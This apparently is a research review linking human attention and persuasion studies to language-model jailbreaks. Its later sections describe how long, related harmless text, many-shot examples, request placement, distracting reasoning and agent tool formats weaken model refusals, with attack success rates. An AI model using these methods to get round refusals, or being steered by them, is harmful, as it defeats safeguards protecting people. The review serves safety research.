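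Daniel Simons and colleagues combined 38 articles that compared noticing with individual differences and found little sign that people with more general mental capacity miss less. They should miss less if people miss things because that capacity runs out. Tests of working memory and fluid intelligence predict how well people do on many other attention tasks, but none strongly predicted who would notice an unexpected object. Hults and colleagues suggest that noticing the unexpected might not be an ability at all. Load could still matter, because making a task harder might affect everyone about equally.

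### Did they see it and forget?

Most researchers have assumed that people who deny seeing the gorilla did not see it. Jeremy Wolfe proposed in 1999 that people who deny seeing an object may have seen it and immediately forgotten it, which he called inattentional amnesia. Another possibility is that they perceived it too weakly to report it with confidence.

Simons and Chabris considered amnesia unlikely. In a 1983 experiment with Neisser's umbrella woman, Becklen and Cervone stopped the video as soon as she left the scene, so that viewers had less time to forget her. About as many reported her (33%) as after the full video (35%). When the video stopped while she was still on the screen, only 7% mentioned her. Viewers of the gorilla video were also astonished when they watched it again, and some did not believe the gorilla had appeared until they saw the replay. Simons and Chabris admit that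 such evidence may never settle the matter, because a defender of amnesia can always reply that viewers were asked too late.

Rensink's conference abstract *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness* (2025) also attributes most misses to failures of perception rather than memory. Participants tracked moving items through 300 trials, and in half of the trials another item appeared briefly as a cue. Cues that people said they had not seen affected them differently from cues they said they had seen, which would be surprising if they had seen both kinds and forgotten one. People kept missing cues even after they had learned to expect them, so Rensink concludes that lack of attention matters more than lack of expectation. Hults and colleagues would not count this as inattentional blindness. They argue that people who know something may appear will set aside some attention for it, so only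 a truly unexpected object tests what people perceive without attention.

### Separating perception from reluctance

Nearly all of these studies depend on people's answers to questions such as "Did you notice anything unusual?" Nartker and colleagues point out that someone who glimpsed the object might still answer no because they are unsure what they saw, expect to have to describe it, or worry that a yes would suggest they neglected their task.

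Signal detection theory can separate how well people tell something from nothing (their sensitivity) from how willing they are to say yes (their bias). It requires asking the same question of people who saw no extra object, which Nartker and colleagues believe nobody had done in this way before. If H is the share of people who say yes when the object was there, and F is the share who say yes when it was not, then

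d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0. Sensitivity (d′) is 0 when people cannot tell the two situations apart. Bias (c) is positive when people lean toward answering "no".

In the largest of the five experiments, 71% of the people shown an extra shape said they had noticed something, as did about 7.3% of those shown nothing extra. The z values are 0.55 and −1.45, which give a sensitivity (d′) of 2.0 and a bias (c) of 0.45 toward saying no. With the same sensitivity and no bias, about 84% of the first group and 16% of the second would have said yes. By this measure, reluctance to say yes accounts for a sizeable part of the apparent blindness.

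Nartker and colleagues then tested whether people who had said no still knew something about the object. The researchers told these people that there had been an extra object (or, in the later experiments, that there might have been one) and made them choose between two answers, such as left or right, so that they could not just say no again. Each participant could be surprised only once, so the researchers pooled the answers of more than 25,000 people and analysed them as if they came from a single observer.

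| Unexpected item | Denied noticing it | Of those, chose correctly | Miss rate after a reviewer's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line, 0.2 seconds | 29% | 64% (side) | 21% |
| Red or blue line, 0.2 seconds | 28% | 59% (colour) | 23% |
| Red line, 0.2 seconds, with confidence ratings | 31% | 56% (side) | 27% |
| Black or white moving shape, 5 seconds | 57% | 54% (shape) | 53% |
| Orange or green moving shape, 5 seconds | 29% | 54% (shape) | 26% |

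Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The percentages of correct choices in the last three rows are calculated from the published miss rates and the reviewer's corrections. People who had missed the orange or green shape also chose its colour correctly about 52% of the time, a tiny advantage that only a sample this large could reveal. In both experiments with moving shapes, they could not say which side the shape had been on.

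The journal eLife published its reviewers' objections alongside the paper. One reviewer accepted the results but thought they showed only that simple questions overstate miss rates by up to about eight percentage points. In the first experiment, 107 people denied noticing the line, and 39 of them chose the wrong side. If those 39 were guessing, about 39 others must have guessed correctly, which leaves 29 who knew the answer. Moving these 29 to the group that noticed lowers the miss rate from 29% to 21%. Nartker and colleagues reply that this calculation assumes people either saw the line or did not, whereas they think perception comes in degrees, so someone can have a little information about the line and still choose the wrong side.

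The same reviewer questioned the result for people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing. These 204 people chose the correct side about 60% of the time, but 18 of them also said they were highly confident about the side. The reviewer thought those 18 had misread the question and expected the result to disappear without them. Nartker and colleagues answer that a person can be sure that nothing appeared and equally sure that, if anything did, it was on the left. They add that people who had noticed the line rarely gave such mismatched ratings, although they used the same scale. Excluding all 18 would leave the rest at roughly 57% correct, which could be luck in a group that small. Oddly, the 601 people who were one step less confident did no better than chance.

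A second reviewer objected that many studies ask more than one question. Simons and Chabris asked four, ending with whether viewers had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen, and only one person who had said no to the first question changed their answer later. Simons and Chabris took this consistency as evidence that the blindness was real. Nartker and colleagues suspect that people dislike taking back what they have just said. Both explanations predict the same answers, so the follow-up questions can't be used to tell which is right.

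This reviewer also asked whether correct guesses prove that people saw anything consciously, since people can guess above chance about pictures shown too briefly to see. Nartker and colleagues concede that unconscious processing could explain their data. They prefer to explain them by weak conscious perception, but call this interpretation tentative and secondary to their main finding.

That main finding makes it unlikely that everyone who says no completely failed to perceive the object. Amnesia cannot be the whole explanation either, because some people could still report the object's features afterwards. But weak perception does not explain most misses of things that stay in view for several seconds. In those cases, the people who said no did only slightly better than guessing. The useful result for a comparison with language models is that people can retain information about a thing without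 reporting it or acting on it.

### Does it help to know about the effect?

In *Monkeying around with the gorillas in our midst* (2010), Simons tested whether knowing about the original gorilla video helps people notice other unexpected events. He made a new version in which a curtain also changed colour and one of the players left. Everyone who knew the original video spotted the gorilla, while about half of the others missed it. But according to Science 2.0, only 17% of those who knew about the gorilla noticed at least one of the other changes, compared with 29% of those who didn't. Simons describes the first group as slightly less likely to notice, so the result is better evidence that general knowledge of the effect doesn't help than that it does harm. He also showed the video to an audience of vision scientists, most of whom knew the original. The University of Illinois News Bureau reports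 that most still missed at least one of the other changes.

Simons had considered that people might look only for a gorilla and relax once they had found it. Radiologists call a similar problem "satisfaction of search". After finding one abnormality, they become more likely to overlook the next.

More specific warnings help. The students in Barnhart and colleagues' study rarely lost track of the coin once they knew it might move, though practice may have contributed. Hults and colleagues describe a comparable result with brain scans of 60 patients known to have lesions. Neuroradiologists missed lesions in 21 of the patients during routine readings. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. A warning seems to work when it tells people what to look for, which changes their attentional set, but it does little to help them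 notice other unexpected things.

### Do experts notice more?

Studies disagree on whether expertise helps people notice unexpected things. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness* recounts that people who had played basketball for more than ten years were more likely than novices to see the gorilla in the original video. But in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional fingerprint analysts missed the large version more often than novices did. They think this was probably a sign of skill, because the analysts filtered out what was irrelevant to the match.

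Most medical studies have been too small to show whether expertise helps people notice unexpected things. Four of Drew's 24 radiologists saw the gorilla and none of 25 untrained people did, but so few people saw it that the difference is weak evidence. A survey of 699 anaesthesiologists and residents was large enough, but only 34 reported a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray. It was reported by 4% of the anaesthesiologists and 7% of the residents, who were still in training. Years of experience made no reported difference to whether radiologists missed the breast mass.

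Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers hid. A gun matters to a police officer, but a gorilla is irrelevant to matching fingerprints, so experience could make the gun easier to notice and the gorilla harder. The basketball players may have had a different advantage, because following passes was easier for them and left more attention for the rest of the scene. Practice helped Neisser's viewers in the same way, with 48% noticing the umbrella woman after two practice trials, compared with 21% of those who had none.

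Hults and colleagues accept that training can teach people to anticipate more of the things that might go wrong, but doubt that it helps them notice truly unexpected problems. To catch those, they recommend review by someone with a different task or different expectations.

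## Does distraction make people easier to persuade?

A jailbreak has to get past a model's refusal, so a closer human comparison is someone who understands a message or request and would normally reject it, but accepts it because they are distracted. Viewers who miss the gorilla are a weaker comparison because they are not resisting anything.

### Interrupting people's thoughts

In 1964 Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby proposed that people defend their opinions by silently arguing with the speaker, so distracting them should make them easier to persuade. They tested this with a speech attacking college fraternities. Some students watched a film of the speaker, while others heard the same speech as they watched an amusing, unrelated film about a painter. Fraternity members who watched the unrelated film moved further toward the speaker's view than those who watched the speaker. The choice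 of film made no such difference to students outside the fraternities, who had less reason to argue back.

However, the painter film was entertaining, so the fraternity members may have been more easily persuaded because they were enjoying themselves. The experiment also could not show whether distraction suppresses counterarguments or thinking in general, because most of the thoughts people have about a message they dislike are counterarguments.

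Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock separated the two possibilities in 1976 by varying the quality of the arguments. Students listened to a message calling for a 20% rise in tuition at their university, supported by arguments that were either easy or hard to refute. Meanwhile, they recorded where an X flashed on a screen. It appeared every 15, 5 or 3 seconds, or not at all. As distraction increased, students agreed more with the weak message and less with the strong one. When they listed their thoughts afterwards, the more distracted students had fewer objections to the weak message and fewer favourable thoughts about the strong one. A second experiment, with a message in favour of lower tuition, produced the same pattern.

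Distraction therefore makes people easier to persuade when the case is weak and harder to persuade when it is strong, because it interrupts whatever they would have thought. Later experiments with other messages support this. In one set, distraction made argument strength matter less and participants' mood matter more. When participants had more time to think, distraction no longer reduced the effect of argument strength.

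If distraction works by interrupting objections, it should have little effect when people have none. *The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change* (1976), a thesis from the University of British Columbia, used a cultural truism as its topic, a belief so widely shared that people rarely have to defend it. Distraction did not increase persuasion, perhaps because people had no arguments ready for it to interrupt. But a null result can have many causes, and the thesis recommends a test with a more controversial topic.

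### Do people believe a statement before they reject it?

Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues made a more radical proposal, that distraction helps falsehoods because people believe a statement before they assess it. They took the idea from Spinoza, who held that people accept a statement in the act of understanding it, and that rejecting it is a separate step. Descartes had held that people can understand a statement without taking a position and then judge it true or false. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares the mind to a library. Descartes's librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on non-fiction, so an untagged book is one nobody has checked. Spinoza's librarian tags only the fiction, so a novel nobody has checked looks like non-fiction.

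The two libraries differ only if something interrupts the librarian. Interruption should make Spinoza's librarian mistake fiction for non-fiction, but never the reverse. To test this, the researchers showed 35 students invented translations from Hopi, such as "a twyrin is a doctor", each usually followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone sounded just after that word, and the students had to press a button quickly. In a second experiment, participants saw smiling men whose happiness the researchers labelled as true or false, and on interrupted trials they had to tell a high tone from a low one. The table shows how often participants later identified each kind of item correctly.

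| Item | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True translation | 55% | 58% |
| False translation | 55% | 35% |
| Sincere smile | 60% | 65% |
| Insincere smile | 65% | 35% |

Interruption impaired performance only on the false items. Warning participants that a smile was insincere did not protect them, so they apparently could not choose to start from disbelief. In a third experiment, participants learned facts about an imaginary animal and then judged statements about it. Even without an interruption, skimming a false statement a few seconds earlier lowered their accuracy on it from 83% to 76%.

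These experiments were small. Each student in the first saw only two interrupted false translations, and the second analysed data from 18 people who each saw two interrupted insincere smiles. They also measured what people remembered about a label rather than whether they acted on a falsehood.

*You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) tested how distraction affects a decision. Participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports in which false statements were printed in red. These statements made the crime seem worse in one report and less serious in the other. Half of the participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a row of numbers moving across the screen. Yudkowsky's essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* (2007) gives the average sentences. Distracted participants recommended about 11 years when the false statements made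 the crime seem worse and 5.8 years when they made it seem less serious. Undistracted participants recommended 7.0 and 6.0 years.

### Rejection without effort

Participants in the glark and Hopi translation studies were unusual in that they knew nothing that could contradict what they read. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, argue that people routinely check statements against their knowledge as part of understanding them. In their experiments, people with relevant knowledge efficiently rejected false statements, such as "soft soap is edible", even while doing a second task.

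Richter and colleagues also tested whether people reject false sentences when the task does not require them to judge truth. Participants only had to respond to words, but a false sentence still interfered with giving a positive response. The researchers call this an epistemic Stroop effect because the sentence's truth interferes despite being irrelevant to the task, much like the colour word in the Stroop task. The effect suggests that people can reject an obvious falsehood automatically.

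Gilbert's pattern also depends on the form of the statement. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* gives the example "Amy is liberal", and the pattern does not appear with statements like this. People who learn that the statement is false can remember that Amy is conservative instead of storing the original statement marked as false. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor gives them no such replacement, because it doesn't tell them what a twyrin is.

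Even the results with meaningless statements may have another explanation. Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder suspected that people who have forgotten a label tend to guess "true". They repeated the Hopi experiment with 86 people and, as in Gilbert's results, distraction reduced correct "false" answers but not correct "true" ones. They then used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. By this analysis, distraction impaired memory for the "true" labels but not the "false" ones, and made people more inclined to guess "true". With real trivia, it impaired memory for both labels. Neither result fits the idea that the mind tags only false statements.

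Gilbert and colleagues had considered whether guessing could explain their results. They noted that participants who misjudged a translation they had never seen called it false more often than true. But people may guess differently about a statement they remember seeing, so this check does not rule out guessing. Chris Street and Alan Kingstone found in 2016 that distraction no longer increased "true" answers once participants could also answer "unsure".

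The crime-report findings have not replicated cleanly either. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, had 74 students listen to similar reports in which one voice read the true statements and another read the false ones. Half of the students also counted every form of the French verb *avoir*. The false statements affected both groups' judgements of the criminals by about half a standard deviation. Counting did worsen memory in general, so the task was demanding enough to have some effect.

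A second experiment, with 43 students, used written reports and a digit task much like the original. Distraction again did not reliably change how much the false statements affected judgements. This is weaker evidence against Gilbert, because the distracted students responded correctly on only 18% of the digit trials and may have largely given up on the task. Pantazi and colleagues suggest that students may also have become better at multitasking since the 1990s, though they did not test this.

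These studies cast doubt on Spinoza's strong claim that people must believe whatever they understand. But when people have no knowledge of their own to check a statement against, labeling it false often fails to cancel its influence. Distraction may make this worse, though Pantazi and colleagues found a large effect without distraction.

### Confusing people into saying yes

A jailbreak has to get a model to grant a request, which is different from getting it to believe a statement. In 1999 Barbara Davis and Eric Knowles described a sales technique called disrupt-then-reframe. A person selling note cards door to door for charity says that they cost 300 pennies (the disruption), then adds that this is $3 and a bargain (the reframing). *The Role of the Need for Cognitive Closure* (Kardes, Fennis and colleagues, 2007) reports that in the four original experiments, 65% to 90% of people bought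 after hearing the full technique, compared with 25% to 50% of those who heard only part of it or a plain request. The usual explanation is that the odd price interrupts the customer's objections just as they hear a reason to buy.

In a 2009 meta-analysis, Christopher Carpenter and Franklin Boster found that the full technique increased compliance more than the disruption or the reframing alone. Kardes and colleagues found the same effect outside charity sales. In a supermarket, 65% of about 74 customers bought a box of sweets after hearing the price as "100 Eurocents" and then "1 Euro", compared with 44% of those who heard only the price in euros. Both groups heard that it was a bargain, so the difference came from the odd price and the two-second pause after it. In another experiment, a confederate asked 155 Dutch students to pay €3 to join an interest group, and 30% agreed after the full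 technique, compared with 13% without the disruption.

Kardes and colleagues doubt that distraction is the whole explanation. They think the odd price makes people uncomfortably uncertain, and that they seize on the reframing because it ends the discomfort. In the student experiment, the technique raised compliance from 17% to 43% among people with a strong need for definite answers, but only from 9% to 16% among the rest, an increase that could be due to chance. In a third experiment, about a tuition increase, people with a strong need for definite answers were less favourable after disruption without reframing than after a plain request with reframing, so interrupting their objections was evidently not enough to persuade them.

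A later field test was inconclusive. Feeley, Dietrich and Musone (2014), in *Replicating the Pique Technique of Compliance-Gaining*, asked 169 people leaving arts events for a donation, using one of four wordings. Of those who heard the disrupt-then-reframe wording, 31% gave money, compared with 16% of those who heard a plain request. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 40 people per wording, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

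Feeley and colleagues mainly studied the pique technique, in which someone asks for an unusual amount of money, such as 37 cents. It did not work in any of their three experiments. *A meta-analysis of the pique technique of compliance* did find an overall benefit across 17 comparisons, with a correlation of 0.27 between using the technique and getting a yes. The technique worked better for smaller amounts and when the person asking gave a reason.

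The pique technique, which involves asking passersby for an odd amount of money, rests on a theory that reverses Gilbert's. People often refuse a stranger's request for money out of habit, and the odd amount is supposed to make them stop and think. In an earlier study that Feeley and colleagues review, the technique increased compliance only among people who asked what the money was for. Those people may have been more willing to give in the first place, but the result raises the possibility that some refusals are automatic and that agreement takes thought. If so, an unusual request could succeed by attracting attention rather than using it up.

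### If a model's refusal took extra effort

If a language model initially treats every request as something to answer and has to do further work to refuse, Gilbert's account would predict that surrounding text that interfered with this work would turn refusals into answers, but would not turn answers to harmless requests into refusals. The model would also still understand what it was reading. If the same text made its answers to harmless requests equally unreliable, general confusion would be the simpler explanation.

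How much work the surrounding text gives the model should also matter more than the text's length. A short but difficult task should weaken refusal more than a long passage that needs no response, just as Petty, Wells and Brock's students were affected more when the X appeared more often. Letting the model reason before it answers should restore some refusals, as extra time helped distracted people weigh arguments.

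Richter and colleagues' results suggest that a distracted model would probably still refuse requests that closely resemble the ones it learned to refuse in training, and would start complying first with requests whose harm it has to work out. If an attacker adds reasons for complying, distraction would probably make bad reasons more persuasive and good ones less so.

If a model refuses out of habit, the way a passer-by automatically says no, giving it extra work would not weaken the refusal much, but unfamiliar wording might, even in a short and simple input. In that case, more time to reason could lead to fewer refusals rather than more.

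## Does a long context weaken a model's refusal?

The simplest way to distract a language model is to add irrelevant text to its prompt. This can make the model worse at ordinary tasks, and several experiments suggest that it can also make the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Worse performance doesn't necessarily lead to fewer refusals, because a model that loses track of a harmful request can't fulfil it.

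### Distraction in ordinary tasks

The best-known early result is the "lost in the middle" effect. Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models did best when it was at the very beginning or end of the context and worst when it was in the middle. According to *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026), this happened with GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3, both from 2023, and even with models designed for long inputs.

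The effect of an answer's position is now much smaller. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 20 documents per question in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. In English, moving the answer changed accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller model. Position mattered more in some other languages, such as Arabic, where DeepSeek-V4's accuracy varied by 6.2 points. It had almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

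Irrelevant text also has little effect on the average scores of recent models, but individual answers change more than the averages show. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by no more than 2.1. One of the benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, tests academic knowledge and reasoning. On the tenth of its questions where the made-up words did the most harm, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 26 points, after a correction for chance variation. Gains on other questions offset most of this loss. The affected questions differed from model to model, so nobody could have identified them just by reading the questions. If refusals change in the same way, a model could refuse as many harmful requests as before and still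 answer a few that it used to refuse.

Distracting text lowers a model's scores more when it looks relevant to the task. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models from 2025 on 11 datasets. A random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score by 9%, while text written to look relevant without being useful lowered it by 38%. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the drops were 15% and 30%. The averages are harmonic means, which one very low score can pull down sharply, so these figures may exaggerate the typical drop.

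*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to find a number in its context. As many as 100 distracting sentences did not reduce accuracy when their numbers had a different label. But 20 distractors reduced accuracy to zero when they differed from the correct sentence only in the number. One such sentence among 50 distractors reduced it to 67%, and two reduced it to 33%. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, but the difference between the two kinds of distractor is too large to be chance.

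Training can make models less distractible. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents lowered the model's scores on factual questions by 30–40%. Training it on questions accompanied by irrelevant text reduced the drop to 10%. Such results therefore apply to particular models and their training, not to transformers in general.

Lee and colleagues also claim that random text is enough to get past a model's guardrails, but their evidence is weak. They cite a test of social bias on which Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 94% to 60.5% when the added text was written to look relevant. Random documents lowered the score only to 90%. The test also did not ask the model to do anything it had learned to refuse.

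### Harmful requests inside harmless text

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested refusal directly by surrounding each of 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, with long, harmless text on a related topic. The text could not contain the answer. For comparison, they tried many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the context with examples of a model answering harmful questions. The table gives the attack success rates for four models from 2024 and early 2025.

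| Model | Request alone | In harmless, related text | After many harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |

The harmless text clearly made Llama and Qwen less safe. The evidence for Gemini is much weaker, because six percentage points is only about five requests out of 80. Mistral's small decline could also be due to chance.

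Shah and colleagues measured refusal and success separately. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with one of a list of standard phrases, and used a trained classifier to judge whether the model had fulfilled the request. An answer can be neither a refusal nor a success, for instance if the model ignores the request and writes a summary of the surrounding text. As the text grew longer, Mistral refused less often but did not fulfil more requests, so counting only refusals would have made the attack look successful. Shah and colleagues conclude that the long context weakened both Mistral's tendency to refuse and its ability to carry out the request.

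Longer inputs cost more to process, so an attacker could spend the same money on more attempts with the request alone. Shah and colleagues compared the two strategies and found that adding some surrounding text produced more successes for every budget they considered. They did not count the cost of writing the text, which an attacker can reuse.

### Does dilution explain the results?

One explanation, refusal dilution, is that as harmless text fills the context, the harmful request becomes a smaller part of it, so whatever in the request triggers a refusal has less influence on the answer. Shah and colleagues found that the topic of the text and the position of the request made a difference, which the amount of text alone would not explain.

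On Llama-3.1-8B, unrelated text had much less effect than related text of similar length. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that the model attends little to unrelated text but more to related text, which takes attention away from the request. This would refine the dilution theory by weighting each token by how strongly it competes with the request. It would also fit the retrieval test, where only sentences that closely resembled the correct one hurt performance.

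Related text may have worked better for other reasons. An educational passage about a dangerous subject might make a request on that subject look like part of a lesson, which would change how the model interprets the request rather than how much it attends to it. The passage might also supply facts or vocabulary that help the model write a fuller answer, even if it does not contain the answer. The unrelated text was HTML, the code behind web pages, so it differed from the related text in format as well as topic. A better comparison would use ordinary prose on a different subject.

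In contexts of about 20,000 tokens, the attack worked best when the request came first. As the request moved toward the end, Llama steadily refused more often and fulfilled fewer requests. Qwen refused least often when the request was near the middle, but it also fulfilled the fewest requests there, apparently because it often missed them.

The order of the text helps show where refusal fails, because text after the request cannot change how the model processes the request. If the harmless text mainly stopped the model from recognising the request as harmful, the attack should work best with the request at the end, but Shah and colleagues found the opposite.

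There are two proposed explanations for the effect of position. The first is that models may give more weight to nearby tokens when they write, so a distant request has less influence. The second is that models have mostly learned to refuse from examples in which the refusal comes straight after the request, so thousands of tokens in between make the situation unfamiliar. Distance should also make a model worse at carrying out the request, yet attacks succeeded most often when the request was furthest from the answer. Any loss of ability must therefore have been smaller than the loss of refusal, which suggests that refusing and complying depend on the request in different ways.

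In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models from 2024 on 50 harmful requests, with up to 128,000 tokens of other text. Harmless questions and answers, ordinary prose and even meaningless dummy text all made some models more likely to comply. The researchers conclude that the length of the added text matters more than its content.

However, their main experiments also included an instruction that gave the model a role to weaken its refusals. With a harmless instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the context was close to its maximum length. The dummy text may therefore have strengthened another attack instead of working by itself. Success also did not show the steady rise with length that simple dilution would predict. With question-and-answer examples, it typically peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and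 rose again near the maximum. The fall could mean that the models became less able to answer, rather than more cautious.

### Teaching by example

Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic introduced many-shot jailbreaking in 2024. It also needs a long context, but its proposed mechanism is learning rather than distraction. Language models can pick up a task from examples in their context without further training. For instance, a few translated sentences can show a model that it should translate the next one. Many-shot jailbreaking uses such examples to teach a model that answering harmful questions is the expected behaviour. A pure distraction would work even if the model learned nothing from the surrounding text.

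Shah and colleagues' results suggest that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses. Gemini was the most vulnerable of the four models to harmful examples and the least vulnerable to harmless text. Mistral fulfilled 58% of the requests on their own but only 12.5% after the harmful examples, so the examples may have made it more cautious.

Kim and colleagues question whether many-shot jailbreaking works by teaching harmful behaviour. In their experiments, total length mattered more than the number of examples, and harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones, or better on the Llama models. Repeating a single harmless example hundreds of times also worked. Harmless examples could still teach a model that every question gets an answer. But dummy text with no questions or answers also worked, so learning from examples cannot explain all of their results.

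Kim and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from using examples on a wider range of topics, whereas Anil and colleagues did find a benefit. Kim and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the source of the examples. They used public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new examples with models that had no safety training. If a model learns to comply only from harmful examples that are unfamiliar to it, tests with public examples would understate how much many-shot jailbreaking depends on this learning.

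### Newer models

Most models released in 2025 usually refuse a plainly worded harmful request even in a very long context. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) hid 100 harmful requests in the text of unrelated books and tested 15 models. The average share of requests that the models did not fulfill was 100% with no other text, 96% in 16,000 tokens and 95% in 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fulfilled none at any length. Gemini 3 Flash was the exception, with its share falling from 100% to 72% and then 55%.

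These averages are strong evidence against the idea that length alone overwhelms refusal, but they are not refusal rates. Fu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if a judge gave it the highest score for fulfilling the request, so a model that overlooked the request counted as safe. This probably happened in some cases, because gpt-oss-20b carried out 95% of harmless requests when they appeared alone but only 75% when they were hidden in 64,000 tokens of text. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a 2023 test set, and developers may have trained their models on similar ones. The books were also unrelated to the requests, so the experiment does not show how these models would respond to the related text that worked best on Llama.

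The models did much worse when they had to infer the harmful request from separate pieces of information. They avoided fulfilling only 55% of such requests on average with no other text, and 42% in a 64,000-token context, so most of the weakness was present before Fu and colleagues added any distracting text. The models usually combined the pieces correctly. Gpt-oss-20b, for example, worked out nearly all of a matching set of harmless requests, even in the longest contexts.

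When Fu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b reason more before answering, it avoided fulfilling inferred harmful requests more often, as the table shows.

| Reasoning effort | No other text | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

A long context weakened the model's safety at every level of reasoning effort, but the effect was smallest at the highest level. The written reasoning of the smaller gpt-oss-20b suggested why. At low effort, 73% of its answers combined the pieces without recognising that the result was harmful, compared with 13% at high effort. This fits the idea that refusing takes extra work when the harm is not obvious, and that distraction can interfere with that work. It conflicts with the idea that refusal is a habit that further thought would weaken. But in these tests the models reasoned after reading the request. Making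 a model reason at length about something else before it reaches the request can weaken refusal.

### Long agent sessions

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out a task in many steps. Its context grows as it works, so the context can become very long even if no attacker adds text. In preliminary tests by Shah and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to comply when the same request was part of a long history of actions.

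Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, found that context length had no consistent effect on refusal. They gave four agents harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, though the paper gives its final level as about 10% in one place and about half the original rate in another. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length.

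Grok's lower refusal rate did not make it more useful to an attacker, because by 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks also fell, from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of its extra refusals. Both models performed better when the random text came before the task instead of after it. In the tests by Shah and colleagues, too, long text did more harm between the request and the answer than before the request.

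Agents differ from chatbots in more than context length. In *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% as an agent. They looked for the cause by measuring how well the refusal direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The table shows the AUROC for the request alone, for the request padded with harmless text to about the length of the agent's input, and for the full agent input, which includes tool descriptions.

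| Model | Request alone | With harmless text | Full agent input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 0.916 | 0.740 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.901 | 0.867 | 0.786 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.815 |

Length explains only a small part of the decline, and most of it came from the structured code format that developers use to describe tools. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the same descriptions as plain text, Llama's AUROC recovered to 0.885. When they kept the format but replaced the words with nonsense, the AUROC stayed low, at 0.776. They suggest that models learn in training to associate this format with taking action, which competes with refusing. Shah and colleagues had attributed the weaker safety of agents mainly to long contexts, but in this experiment the format seems to be the main cause, at least for contexts of this length. However, the comparison measured a signal inside the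 models, and Pan and colleagues did not report how often the models refused when only the length changed.

OpenAI has also acknowledged problems in long conversations. In August 2025, it wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange continues, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. For example, ChatGPT might at first direct someone to a suicide hotline, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI described changes meant to help the model notice risks that emerge gradually. Long conversations also involve persuasion, habit and changes of subject, so such failures are not evidence that length is the cause.

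Recent safety reports describe progress but don't isolate the effect of length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sessions. OpenAI tested this partly with attackers that adapted over several turns, so the results combine the effect of length with that of a more skilful attack. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 over several turns.

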